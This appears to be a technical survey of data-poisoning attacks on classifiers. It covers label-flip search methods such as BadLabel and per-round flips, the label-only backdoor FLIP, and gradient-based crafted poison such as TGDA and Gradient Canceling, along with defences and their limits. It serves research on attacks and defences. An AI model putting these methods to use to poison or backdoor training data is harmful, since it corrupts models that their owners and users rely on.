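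Measuring the error rate of a small class accurately requires a large test set. With 30 test examples from the class and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The number of training runs is less of an obstacle. Running ten seeds for each combination of five flip rates and two flip patterns, plus ten clean runs, makes 110 runs. Baygorrea and Gomes needed less than two minutes per run on a single consumer graphics card, so all 110 runs would take about three and a half hours for a network of that size.

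Another useful control is to delete the chosen examples instead of flipping them. If deletion does nearly as much harm, the harm comes mainly from the loss of correct data, and removing suspicious labels will not help much. If flipping does far more harm and the damage appears only in the late epochs, the cause is memorisation, and early stopping should undo most of the damage. If one-sided flips raise the error of a single class even at the best epoch, the decision threshold has probably shifted, and stopping earlier will not correct it.

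## Finding the label flips that do the most harm

An attacker who can change only some of the labels has to decide which ones. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, state this choice as a bilevel problem for data with two classes. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of training example $i$ and 0 if not, with exactly $B$ flips among $m$ examples. The attacker solves

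$$\max_{u}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(w(u);x_j,y_j\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad w(u)=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\bigl(w;x_i,\tilde y_i(u)\bigr)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the labels $\tilde y$ after the flips. The left-hand part measures the trained model's loss on $n$ clean validation examples.

Finding the most harmful set of flips exactly would require trying every possible set, because the harm from one flip depends on the others. There are about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. At a thousand training runs a second, trying them all would take about 17 billion years. With ten classes, the attacker must also choose each new label, and for 1,800 flips among the 60,000 MNIST images, the number of possibilities has more than 5,000 digits. For neural networks, even the harm from a single set of flips is uncertain, because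 training runs from different starting weights produce different networks.

### Why concentrated flips do more harm

A simple model shows which labels an attacker should flip. Suppose a learner divides the inputs into regions and gives each region its most common label. There are 60,000 correctly labelled examples, 100 in each of 600 regions, and the attacker can flip 3% of the labels, or 1,800. If the attacker spreads the flips evenly, each region gets three false labels and no predictions change. But 51 flips are enough to change a region's prediction, so the attacker can instead change the predictions for 35 regions, which hold 5.8% of the inputs. Flipping all 100 labels in each targeted region would waste nearly half the flips and change the predictions for only 3% of the inputs.

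The 51 false labels must also all assign the same wrong class. If the attacker split them evenly between two wrong classes, the true class would still have the most labels, and the attacker would need 67 flips to change that.

Regions where the classes overlap take fewer flips to take over, but doing so adds fewer errors. If 60 of 100 emails of some kind are spam, 11 flips reverse the majority and raise the learner's error there from 40% to 60%. That is 20 extra errors for 11 flips, compared with 100 for 51 in a clean region. Both come to a little under two errors per flip, so this learner's error rate rises by at most twice the share of labels flipped. Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and got increases of 29 and 36 points, which are within the 40-point limit.

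A single straight boundary can lose much more, because it cannot bend around a group of false labels. Take a classifier that scores an input $x$ as $wx$ and trains with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-ywx)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. Of 100 positive examples, 97 lie at $x=1$ and three lie far out at $x=40$. The attacker flips those three. For $w$ between −1/40 and 1, the total loss is

$$97(1-w)+3(1+40w)=100+23w$$

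The loss falls as $w$ falls, so training pushes $w$ below zero, where the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. Three flips were enough because the hinge loss grows with distance from the boundary. The example is extreme, and scaling all inputs to the same length would prevent this failure. An MLP can also bend its boundary around the three outliers. Its output layer is still linear, but if the hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, their outputs stay between −1 and 1, so no example can lie 40 units out.

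In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, label flips that were not concentrated did little harm. They added mislabelled copies to MNIST, 3% of the set, replacing each label $y$ with $10-y$. (Taken literally, this leaves the 5s correct.) The accuracy of logistic regression, which has a linear boundary, fell from 92.35% to 90.83%. A three-layer MLP fell from 98.04% to 97.99%, and a convolutional network from 99.13% to 99.12%. The true labels kept their majority everywhere because the originals stayed in the set.

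### Greedy search

Paudice and colleagues replace the impossible search with a greedy one. The attacker flips one label, retrains the classifier, records its loss on the validation set and restores the label. After doing this for every example, the attacker makes the most harmful flip permanent and starts again with the remaining labels. The attacker scores flips by loss instead of by the number of errors because the first few flips in a region usually change no predictions but do lower the classifier's confidence, which raises the loss.

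The researchers tested the method on a linear classifier with 100 training examples, using ten random splits of each data set. With 20 labels flipped, the average error rose to 2.8 times its value without flips on breast-cancer records, 4.5 times on spam and 6.0 times on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The researchers expect the flipped examples to lie far from the decision boundary, where they stand out from their neighbours, and base a defence on this.

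They did not test the method on a neural network, and it needs too many training runs to extend easily to large ones. Flipping 20 of 100 labels takes 1,810 runs. That is practical for an MLP as small as the 572-parameter spam filter that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, even with several random seeds per candidate. Flipping 1,800 of MNIST's 60,000 labels would take 106 million runs, or about 400 years on one graphics card at two minutes per run. That estimate assumes two classes, but MNIST has ten, so each example has nine possible false labels to try.

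### BadLabel

A cheaper search gets its scores from a single training run. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, train a network on the clean data and keep a table with one score for each example and class. After each epoch they subtract from the table a small multiple of the gradient of the loss with respect to the labels. With cross-entropy, that gradient for example $i$ and class $j$ is $-\log p_j(x_i)$, so before normalisation the update is

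$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \alpha \log p_j(x_i)$$

If the network rates a class as unlikely for an example epoch after epoch, that class gets a very low score for the example. The attacker picks the examples with the lowest scores and gives each one its least plausible label. Similar images get similar scores, so the false labels form clusters far from the class boundaries.

The main experiments used PreAct-ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The table compares BadLabel with random flips under ordinary training. The "last" columns average the final ten epochs.

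| Labels flipped | Random, best epoch | Random, last | BadLabel, best epoch | BadLabel, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 76.8% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 79.9% | 64.8% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| 60% | 69.8% | 41.4% | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 17.2% | 17.8% | 13.4% |

Early stopping helps much less against BadLabel. With 40% of labels flipped, stopping at the best epoch saves 15 points under random flips but only three under BadLabel. A cluster of matching false labels is a simple pattern, which a network learns early. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks fitted BadLabel's false labels before the true ones.

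Even at the best epoch, accuracy under BadLabel stays close to the share of labels that are still correct, so flipping a given share of the training labels causes errors on about the same share of the test set. The region argument allows nearly twice that share. BadLabel ranks each example separately and has no rule for leaving a cluster once most of its labels are wrong, so it probably makes many flips in regions where the wrong label is already in the majority. A better search might do more damage with the same number of flips.

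BadLabel also lowered accuracy more than random flips did on DenseNet, another convolutional network. With 40% of labels flipped, DenseNet's accuracy at its best epoch was 57.5% under BadLabel, compared with 83.4% under random flips. On MNIST, with 20% of labels flipped, a network reached 87.8% under BadLabel, compared with 98.7% under random flips.

The paper also tested 11 training methods designed for noisy labels. Many of them rely on false labels having a higher loss than true ones early in training. One such method, DivideMix, trains two networks, each of which sorts the examples by loss into two groups for the other to train on. The high-loss group is treated as unlabelled. DivideMix reached 95.1% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped at random, but only 58.4% with BadLabel, about the same as ordinary training.

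Zhang and colleagues responded with Robust DivideMix. They had noticed that after a few epochs, BadLabel's false labels have a lower loss than the true ones, but their loss rises more when the labels are shifted slightly to increase it. Robust DivideMix therefore shifts every label this way before the first sorting. In later epochs, it discards any sorting in which the two groups do not separate clearly.

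| Labels flipped by BadLabel | DivideMix | Robust DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 92.1% |
| 40% | 58.4% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 28.4% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 6.9% | 27.4% |

These results depend on how far the method shifts the labels, and the best distance varies with the flip rate, which a defender seldom knows. With 60% of labels flipped, accuracy was 76.5% at the setting chosen for that rate but 50.5% at the setting chosen for 40%. Robust DivideMix was also less accurate than the original DivideMix under some ordinary noise. With 40% one-directional flips, for example, it reached 86.9%, compared with 94.2% for the original. The attacker in these tests did not adapt the flips to the new method.

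### Choosing flips again in every round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi instead study an attacker who sees the model at each round of training and picks the label flips that most obstruct the model's next step. This one-step problem has an exact solution for softmax regression.

Recall that the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is the average of $(p_c - T_c)x$ over the batch, where $T$ encodes the labels. Let $\Delta$ be the gradient that the honest labels would give, with one row $\Delta_c$ per class, and let $g$ be the gradient after the flips. The attacker wants $g$ to point as far away from $\Delta$ as possible, which means making their inner product small. The flips change only $T$, so

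$$\langle \Delta, g\rangle = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{c} T_{cn}\,\langle \Delta_c, x_n\rangle$$

where $n$ runs over the examples whose labels the attacker can change. Relabelling example $n$ from its true class $y_n$ to class $c$ lowers the inner product by $1/N$ times $\langle \Delta_c, x_n\rangle - \langle \Delta_{y_n}, x_n\rangle$. The best false label is the class with the largest $\langle \Delta_c, x_n\rangle$, and the gain from using it is

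$$\Gamma_n = \max_c \langle \Delta_c, x_n\rangle - \langle \Delta_{y_n}, x_n\rangle$$

Each example contributes a separate term to the sum, so the attacker only has to rank the examples by $\Gamma_n$ and flip those at the top until the budget runs out or the gains stop being positive. The term $\langle \Delta_c, x_n\rangle$ is how much the honest step would lower the score of class $c$ on that example, and the attacker picks the label whose score would fall the most.

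For example, a batch might contain three inputs, (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 1), from classes A, B and C respectively, and the attacker can flip one label. All weights start at zero, so every class has probability 1/3. With no labels flipped, the gradient has the rows $\Delta_A = (-2,1)/3$, $\Delta_B = (0,-1)/3$ and $\Delta_C = (2,0)/3$.

| Input | True class | $\langle\Delta_A,x\rangle$ | $\langle\Delta_B,x\rangle$ | $\langle\Delta_C,x\rangle$ | Best false label | Gain |
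|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | A | −2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | C | 4.00 |
| (1, 2) | B | 0.00 | −0.67 | 0.67 | C | 1.33 |
| (−1, 1) | C | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.67 | A | 1.67 |

The attacker relabels the first example as C. Without the flip, the inner product of the gradient with itself is 1.11. The flip lowers it by 4/3 to −0.22, so the next training step goes slightly against the honest direction. This example also has the longest input, and length raises the gain as distance did for the linear boundary. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi scaled all their images to unit length, which leaves direction as the main factor. They note that without scaling, long inputs can dominate the ranking and narrow the gap between chosen and random flips.

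The proof covers one step of softmax regression on averaged gradients. It does not show that a series of worst steps leads to the worst final model. For an MLP, the attacker can treat the last hidden layer's outputs as the inputs $x$ and apply the same rule to the output weights. This ignores how the flip affects the earlier layers, so the guarantee does not hold for the whole network.

### What the rule does to an MLP

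El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested their search for harmful flips on a two-layer MLP, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, training for 200 epochs and averaging six runs. It is the only such search covered here that was tested on an MLP. They compared it with a random attacker that had the same number of flips and the same write access. Chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones, and clean test accuracy dropped measurably even when the attacker changed only a small part of each batch. They report that altering 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable. They plot the MLP's accuracy but don't tabulate it, so the results are better for ranking the two attacks than for estimating the exact damage.

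A test on MNIST images of 0s and 1s confirmed that write access $k$ matters more than the flip budget $b$. Raising $k$ consistently made the attack stronger, but raising $b$ did little when $k$ was small. This gives data set owners a reason to limit how many labels any one annotator can edit, even if no annotator could change most of them without being caught.

In distributed training, a server can replace the average of the clients' gradients with something less sensitive to outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values, here 10% at each end, and averages the rest. The rule for choosing flips assumes plain averaging, but flips chosen with it still lowered the MLP's accuracy more than random flips did under both alternatives.

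The chosen flips did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough, an attack in which malicious clients send invented gradients instead of flipping labels. They are hard to filter out because each gradient comes from a real image with a permitted label. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the attacker's gradients for the MLP was within 0.04% of the honest clients' average, so a limit on gradient length would not catch them.

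Two details of the comparison favour the label attack. The tests ran from 5% to 45% corruption, and a mean that trims 10% from each end offers little protection when the share of attackers is much larger than 10%. The experiment also matched the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious clients in Little-is-Enough, but an attacker who flips only some of the labels they can access needs access to more data than that share.

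### When the labels are fixed before training

The per-round rule suits federated learning, where a participant receives the current model in every round and can then choose new labels. The attacker still needs to estimate the honest gradient, which depends on everyone's data, but can do so roughly from the change in the shared model since the previous round.

The experiments gave the attacker much more freedom than an annotator usually has. In each epoch, the attacker could tamper with a new random part of the data. With 10% write access redrawn for 200 epochs, almost every example would come under the attacker's control at some point. In most data sets, annotators submit their labels once and the network trains on the same labels in every epoch, so an annotator who labelled a tenth of the images could alter only that tenth.

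With fixed labels, the attacker also can't adapt to the network as it changes. A flip that disrupts training in the first epoch may have little effect in the fiftieth. The network can memorise a permanent false label, which limits the harm to nearby inputs, but it is less likely to memorise a label that is false in some epochs and true in others.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the model could train a surrogate on the data they control and use it to choose flips. They expect this to be less effective but do not test it. For a fixed data set, the natural version would add up each example's gain over the surrogate's whole training run and flip the labels of the examples with the highest totals. BadLabel already does much the same with a different score. Using the per-round results to judge a fixed data set would require repeating the test with flips chosen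 in advance and a network trained from new starting weights. Until that is done, those results are better evidence about federated MLPs than about ordinary ones.

### Flips against one class

An attacker who wants to hide one class can flip labels in that class alone. *Poisoned Acoustics* flipped the labels of 48 trucks, about 26% of the roughly 182 used for training, and chose them at random without searching for the most harmful flips. The classifier trained on this data labeled 95.7% of trucks as cars. It was a small convolutional network that received each sound as an image of its frequencies over time.

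The reasoning in the previous section implies that flipping 26% of one class should not erase it. An ideal classifier would call a sound a truck when its true probability of being one exceeded 0.68, rather than 0.5, so it would miss only the ambiguous trucks. The result suggests that most trucks were ambiguous to this network, or that it had too few examples to learn them well.

The larger attacks in the same paper support this. The network classified 94.9% of trucks as cars after 96 flips, and 95.7% after 192. The training set contains fewer than 192 trucks, so presumably no truck label was left. A network trained without the label "truck" cannot classify any truck correctly. Trucks make up 2.7% of the data, yet overall accuracy was only 1.2 points below the clean network's. Unless accuracy on the other classes rose, the clean network recognised fewer than half of the trucks. The paper reports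 that it classified almost no trucks as cars, so it may have mistaken them for something else, such as buses. The paper does not give the clean network's accuracy on trucks, which would settle the question.

The test set was also small. In a second experiment, the attacker stamped a white square on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks to create a backdoor. The network misclassified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square, which matches 37 out of 39. The square added nothing because the label flips alone were enough to make the network misclassify nearly all the trucks.

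In an MLP, too, a few label flips can corrupt a large share of a rare class. If a class has 182 examples in a large data set, an annotator who handles a few dozen of them can change about a quarter of the labels the network learns that class from. The damage depends on how well the network separated the class before the flips.

### A backdoor made only of labels

Backdoors usually require the attacker to put the trigger into some of the training inputs. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that changing the labels alone can be enough. Their attack, FLIP, produces a network that responds to a trigger that appears in none of the training images. Its bilevel problem differs from the earlier one only in the outer goal, which is to maximise a weighted sum of attack success rate and clean accuracy. FLIP approximates a solution in three steps.

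1. The attacker trains "expert" networks with an ordinary backdoor. To make a network read trucks with the trigger as deer, they add 5,000 triggered truck images labelled "deer" to CIFAR-10. They save the experts' parameters and batches throughout training.

2. The attacker searches for labels that would move a network in the same way without the triggered images. From a saved point $\theta_k$, they take one training step on the expert's batch to reach $\theta_{k+1}$. They take another step on a copy of the batch in which clean images replace the triggered ones, and reach $\phi_{k+1}$. In the copy each label is "soft", a list of probabilities that the attacker can adjust gradually. They adjust these probabilities to reduce $\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2 / \lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2$, the distance between the two results relative to the length of the expert's step. This avoids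 retraining a network for every candidate, since the attacker only has to trace the effect of a label through one step.

3. The attacker turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. For each image they subtract the score of the true class from the score of the strongest wrong class. They flip the labels with the largest differences, each to its strongest wrong class, and leave the rest alone.

The table shows results for ResNet-32, a convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The wave is a faint ripple across the whole image, and the patches are small black-and-white squares in the four corners.

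| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy (wave) | Attack success, wave | Attack success, patches | Attack success, three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

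The trigger and the choice of which labels to flip both matter a great deal. Relabelling random trucks as deer took about ten times as many flips to create a working backdoor, and so did relabelling the images that most resembled the trigger pixel by pixel.

Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the attack on ResNet-32 in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a paper mainly about detecting such labels. With the wave trigger and 1,500 flips, the attack success rate was 99.7% over three runs. It was 94.7% when the goal was to make the network classify dogs as cats, though a clean network already classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. With a patch in one corner instead of four, the success rate was only 32.4%.

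Of the 1,500 flips in the truck attack, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer", although the method requires neither. The flipped trucks were 26% of all trucks in the training set, the same share as in the acoustic attack. This time the network still recognised ordinary trucks well enough that overall accuracy fell by only about three points. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 trucks, and the network separates them clearly from other classes, so the true labels remained in the majority.

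Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on several convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but on no MLP or recurrent network. The method needs only gradients, so it could run on either. Its strength varied even among convolutional networks. When 3% of the labels were flipped, using labels prepared for each network, the wave succeeded on 82.4% of triggered images for ResNet-18 and 69.5% for VGG-19. Labels prepared for ResNet-32 reached 98% on ResNet-18, better than those prepared for ResNet-18 itself. Labels prepared on a small network had a 40% success rate when the victim was a large pretrained transformer with only its last layer retrained. The attack weakened more when the attacker lacked training images than when the attacker guessed the architecture wrong.

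A variant called softFLIP applies when another model, the teacher, supplies the labels as probabilities. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher does not transfer to a student network trained on clean images with those labels. In one test, the trigger worked on the teacher 99.9% of the time and on the student 0.2% of the time. SoftFLIP transfers the backdoor by adjusting the probabilities.

With ordinary labels, the standard form of FLIP chooses its 3% from the entire training set. In the per-round attack's terms, the attacker has full write access and a small flip budget. The greedy search and BadLabel also assume full write access. Someone who controls the whole label file or labelling tool has this access, but an annotator who labelled 8% of the images can flip only the useful labels within that 8%. Jha and colleagues found that FLIP weakened gradually as the attacker knew fewer of the training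 images, so partial access reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

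## Testing a multi-layer perceptron against crafted training points

An attacker who can add whole examples controls the inputs as well as the labels. Choosing which labels to flip means searching among combinations, but inputs can change gradually. The attacker can therefore start from an ordinary example and improve it in small steps, much as training improves a network. This is again a bilevel problem, and the attacks differ mainly in how they estimate how a change in the poison affects the trained model.

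### How one point changes the validation loss

Let $x_c$ be the input of a poison point whose label the attacker has already fixed. Training on the clean data plus this point minimises the training loss $L_{tr}$ and ends at the parameters $\hat w$. The attacker wants to raise $L_{val}$, the loss on clean validation examples. Moving $x_c$ affects $L_{val}$ only through $\hat w$, so the chain rule gives

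$$\nabla_{x_c} L_{val} = \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L_{val}(\hat w)$$

Backpropagation computes the last factor. The other factor describes how the trained model would change if the poison point moved slightly. Measuring it directly would take one training run per input feature, or 784 runs for a single step on an MNIST image.

If training has reached a minimum, there is a shortcut. The gradient $\nabla_w L_{tr}$ is zero there, and it has to stay zero as $x_c$ moves and $\hat w$ moves with it. Differentiating this condition gives a linear equation for $\partial \hat w/\partial x_c$, and substituting the solution gives the implicit gradient:

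$$\nabla_{x_c} L_{val} = -\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w L_{tr}\right) H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L_{val}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to each pair of parameters. It measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. The attacker moves $x_c$ a small step along this gradient, retrains the model and repeats.

As an example of the formula, suppose a model has one parameter $w$, fitted by least squares to $n$ clean numbers and one poisoned number $x_c$, so that $\hat w$ is their mean. If $L_{tr}$ is half the sum of squared errors, then $H$ is $n+1$ and the mixed derivative is $-1$. If the validation target is $v$, the implicit gradient is $(\hat w - v)/(n+1)$. With 99 clean numbers, increasing $x_c$ by 1 increases $\hat w$ by 0.01.

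Muñoz-González and colleagues estimate that computing and inverting the Hessian $H$ of a model with $p$ parameters takes on the order of $p^3$ time and $p^2$ memory. Their 572-parameter spam filter has a Hessian with about 327,000 entries, which a laptop can handle. An MLP for MNIST with two hidden layers of 784 units has about 1.24 million parameters, and its Hessian would fill about six terabytes.

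Conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations, avoids storing $H$ because it needs only products of $H$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients. But the formula still assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and training usually stops well before the gradient vanishes. The Hessian of a large network also often has no inverse. For these reasons, attackers used the implicit gradient only on convex models until 2017.

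### Running training backwards

Back-gradient optimisation drops the requirement of a minimum. The attacker runs $T$ steps of gradient descent and differentiates the result of those steps, whether or not training has finished. A change in the poison alters every step a little, and each alteration carries through to the steps after it. To add up these effects, the program works from the last step to the first with two running totals. One, $dw$, is the effect on the validation loss of a small change in the current weights. The other, $dx$, is the effect of a small change in the poison point. They start at $dw = \nabla_w L_{val}(w_T)$ and $dx = 0$, and for each step back the program computes

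$$dx \leftarrow dx - \eta\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w L_{tr}\right) dw$$
$$dw \leftarrow dw - \eta H\, dw$$
$$w_{t-1} \leftarrow w_t + \eta \nabla_w L_{tr}(w_t)$$

The first two lines use the old value of $dw$ and need only matrix-vector products. The third recovers the earlier weights by undoing a training step, so the program does not have to store the weights from every step. The reversal is approximate because it uses the gradient at $w_t$, while the forward step used the gradient at $w_{t-1}$. The two gradients are close when the learning rate is small.

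The memory saving matters for large networks. For the spam filter, 200 steps take up only 114,400 numbers, so anyone testing a network that small can store them all.

Muñoz-González and colleagues started each poison point as a copy of a training email with its label flipped, then optimised the points one at a time. They used 200 training steps for the MLP and averaged the results over ten random splits, each with 100 emails for training and 400 for validation. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the MLP's error rose to about 25%, compared with about 30% for logistic regression and Adaline, an early linear classifier. A second data set described 530 ransomware programs and 549 harmless ones by 400 yes-or-no features. The MLP was about as vulnerable as the linear models on this data.

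A result in the same paper suggested that larger networks would be harder to poison. The researchers added 10 crafted points to 1,000 MNIST images of three digits. The error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, but the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters barely changed.

### Training a generator of poison

Optimising poisoned points one by one is slow when the attacker needs more than a thousand. Lu and colleagues used a generator, a second network that takes a training image and its label and outputs an altered image. The attacker optimises the generator's parameters $\theta$ instead of the pixels, so each update changes all the poisoned points. The running time does not grow with their number.

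They call the method total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). It proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker trains the generator to reproduce its input, so that its first outputs look like ordinary images, and trains a copy of the victim network on clean data.

2. The attacker takes one step that changes the generator to raise the validation loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, D_\theta$, where

$$D_\theta = -\left(\nabla_\theta\nabla_w L_{tr}\right) H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L_{val}$$

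3. The copy of the victim takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean data plus the current poison. The attacker then returns to the previous step, and continues for 200 epochs.

4. The attacker freezes the poison. A new network trains from scratch on the clean data plus the poison, and its clean accuracy is the result.

The formula for $D_\theta$ is the implicit gradient again, with $\theta$ in place of $x_c$. TGDA evaluates it at the victim's current weights, even though they are not at a minimum, and uses conjugate gradient instead of computing the inverse. This is faster but less exact. The labels stay correct, and the poison made against the networks looks much like ordinary digits.

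Several of these details affect the damage. A three-layer MLP on MNIST lost 1.50 points of accuracy when the generator was pretrained and 0.57 when it was not. It lost 0.02 points when the copy of the victim never trained on the poison during the attack.

### Results on full data sets

Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on the full MNIST set with 3% added poison. The table shows how far each attack lowered clean accuracy, in percentage points, and how many hours it took to run.

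| Attack | Logistic regression (92.35% clean) | MLP (98.04% clean) | Convolutional network (99.13% clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 (0 h) | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.01 (0 h) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

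In the min-max attack, the attacker raises the loss on the training set, including the poisoned points, instead of the loss on clean validation data. The attack can achieve this objective without doing any harm, because a network can have a high loss on the poisoned points and still classify clean images well. The improved version also steers training towards a chosen bad model. It matched TGDA on logistic regression but not on the networks.

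The MLP's 1.50-point drop in accuracy means that it misclassified 150 more of the 10,000 test images, raising its error rate from 1.96% to 3.46%. That is a serious drop for a system that depends on very few errors, but much smaller than one might expect from the 2017 results. Even when the attacker added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the MLP's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

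The networks lost more on CIFAR-10, again with 3% poison:

| Attack | Small convolutional network (69.44% clean) | ResNet-18 (94.95% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 0.45 (0 h) | 0.16 (0 h) |
| MetaPoison | 1.13 (35 h) | 2.05 (108 h) |
| TGDA | 4.29 (42 h) | 5.54 (162 h) |

The gap may exist partly because MetaPoison was designed to cause errors on chosen inputs and the researchers adapted it to lower general accuracy. They did not test an MLP on CIFAR-10, but the results on the two data sets show that a network's resistance on MNIST poorly predicts its resistance on a harder task.

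### Why small training sets misled

The 2017 spam test and the 2022 MNIST test differ in task, network, poisoning fraction and training set size. Size matters on its own. With the poisoning fraction held at 3% on a two-digit version of MNIST, the older attacks weakened as the training set grew.

This is probably because small training sets have gaps. Among 100 emails, many kinds of email appear once or not at all, so one or two poison points can decide how the network classifies them. Most ways of writing a digit appear many times in a set of 42,000 digit images, and the poison has to outweigh all of those examples. Simple arithmetic does not explain the difference. In the one-parameter model, each poisoned number has less influence in a larger set, but the attacker has proportionally more of them, so their total influence stays the same.

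The attacker's search also becomes harder with more poison images. Three images have 2,352 pixels to optimise, while 1,260 images, or 3% of 42,000, have almost a million. An attack that adjusts one image at a time while holding the others fixed will probably find a poorer solution to the larger problem. It will also take far longer, which is easy to miss when testing on a small sample. Back-gradient optimisation took 239 hours for the MLP, or roughly 11 minutes per image if it made 1,260 images.

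TGDA did four times as much damage as back-gradient optimisation on the same full training set, so part of the MLP's apparent resistance was due to the weakness of the older search. Full-size tests with the older attacks had therefore underestimated the danger to large training sets, after tests on small samples had exaggerated it.

Researchers still test attacks on small samples. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests an attack on a regression model with 100 training examples. That is reasonable for comparing optimisation methods, but the resulting error rates are weak evidence about a system trained on 100,000.

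### Poison made for one model and used on another

An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture has to craft the poison on a surrogate model. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison crafted on one linear classifier harmed the other about as much as poison crafted on the target itself, and had a smaller but noticeable effect on the MLP. Poison crafted on the MLP had much less effect on the linear models. They concluded that attacks transfer more easily from linear models to nonlinear ones than the other way round.

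The full MNIST results do not support that as a general rule. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each victim lost to TGDA.

| Poison crafted on | Logistic regression | MLP | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| MLP | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison crafted against logistic regression hardly affected the MLP, but poison crafted against the convolutional network harmed it almost as much as poison crafted against the MLP itself. Hiding the MLP's architecture would therefore have given little protection. The convolutional network's poison also harmed logistic regression more than the poison crafted against logistic regression did, so TGDA had not found the worst poison even for the simplest model in the test.

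### Which models poison can produce

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that heuristic attacks have become more appealing because the bilevel problem takes so much computation to solve. An attacker can avoid most of that computation by first choosing a bad model and then looking for training data that would produce it. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) studied which target models poisoned data can produce and how much of it they require.

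Gradient descent can settle at a target $w$ only if the total gradient there is zero. If the poison is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean set, the condition is

$$g_{clean}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{poison}(w) = 0$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient. Two-class logistic regression shows why this can require a lot of poison. Take the inner product of both terms with $w$. If $\langle w, g_{clean}\rangle$ is positive, the clean data push the target towards smaller weights and lower confidence, and the poison has to hold it up. A poison point that the target already classifies with margin $t$ contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$, which is never below about −0.28. A larger margin does not help, because confidently classified points have almost no gradient. The attacker therefore needs at least

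$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{\langle w, g_{clean}(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

If the inner product is 0.14, the poison must be at least half the size of the clean set. If it is negative, there is no such minimum. The same reasoning applies to the output layer of a neural network, where it gives a minimum amount of poison that may not be enough.

To choose target weights, the researchers directly changed a trained network's weights in the direction that raised its loss, limiting the size of the change. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, then adjusts the poison inputs to bring the total gradient at the target as close to zero as possible. Because the target stays fixed, the attacker does not have to retrain the victim while optimising the poison.

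The target chosen for the MLP was 20.03 points less accurate than the clean network. The two-class formula puts the threshold for reaching it at 2.48, about two and a half times as much poison as clean data. This figure is a rule of thumb here, because the bound proved for ten classes is about four times lower. With poison at the 2.48 ratio, a retrained MLP lost 19.05 points, nearly as much as the target. With 3% poison, the MLP could not reach the target but still lost 6.10 points, four times as much as under TGDA.

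Most of this gain seems to come from the choice of target. When Lu and colleagues aimed Gradient Canceling at a model that TGDA had produced with 100% poison, 3% poison lowered the MLP's accuracy by only 1.39 points.

The threshold $\tau$ applies to a single target, so a defender can't conclude from a high threshold that smaller amounts of poison are harmless. A different bad model may have a lower threshold. For example, halving all the weights in a linear classifier without an offset lowers the model's confidence and its threshold without changing any predictions. Halving the MLP target's weights reduced its threshold from 2.48 to 1.41 and increased the damage done by 3% poison from 6.10 points to 9.29.

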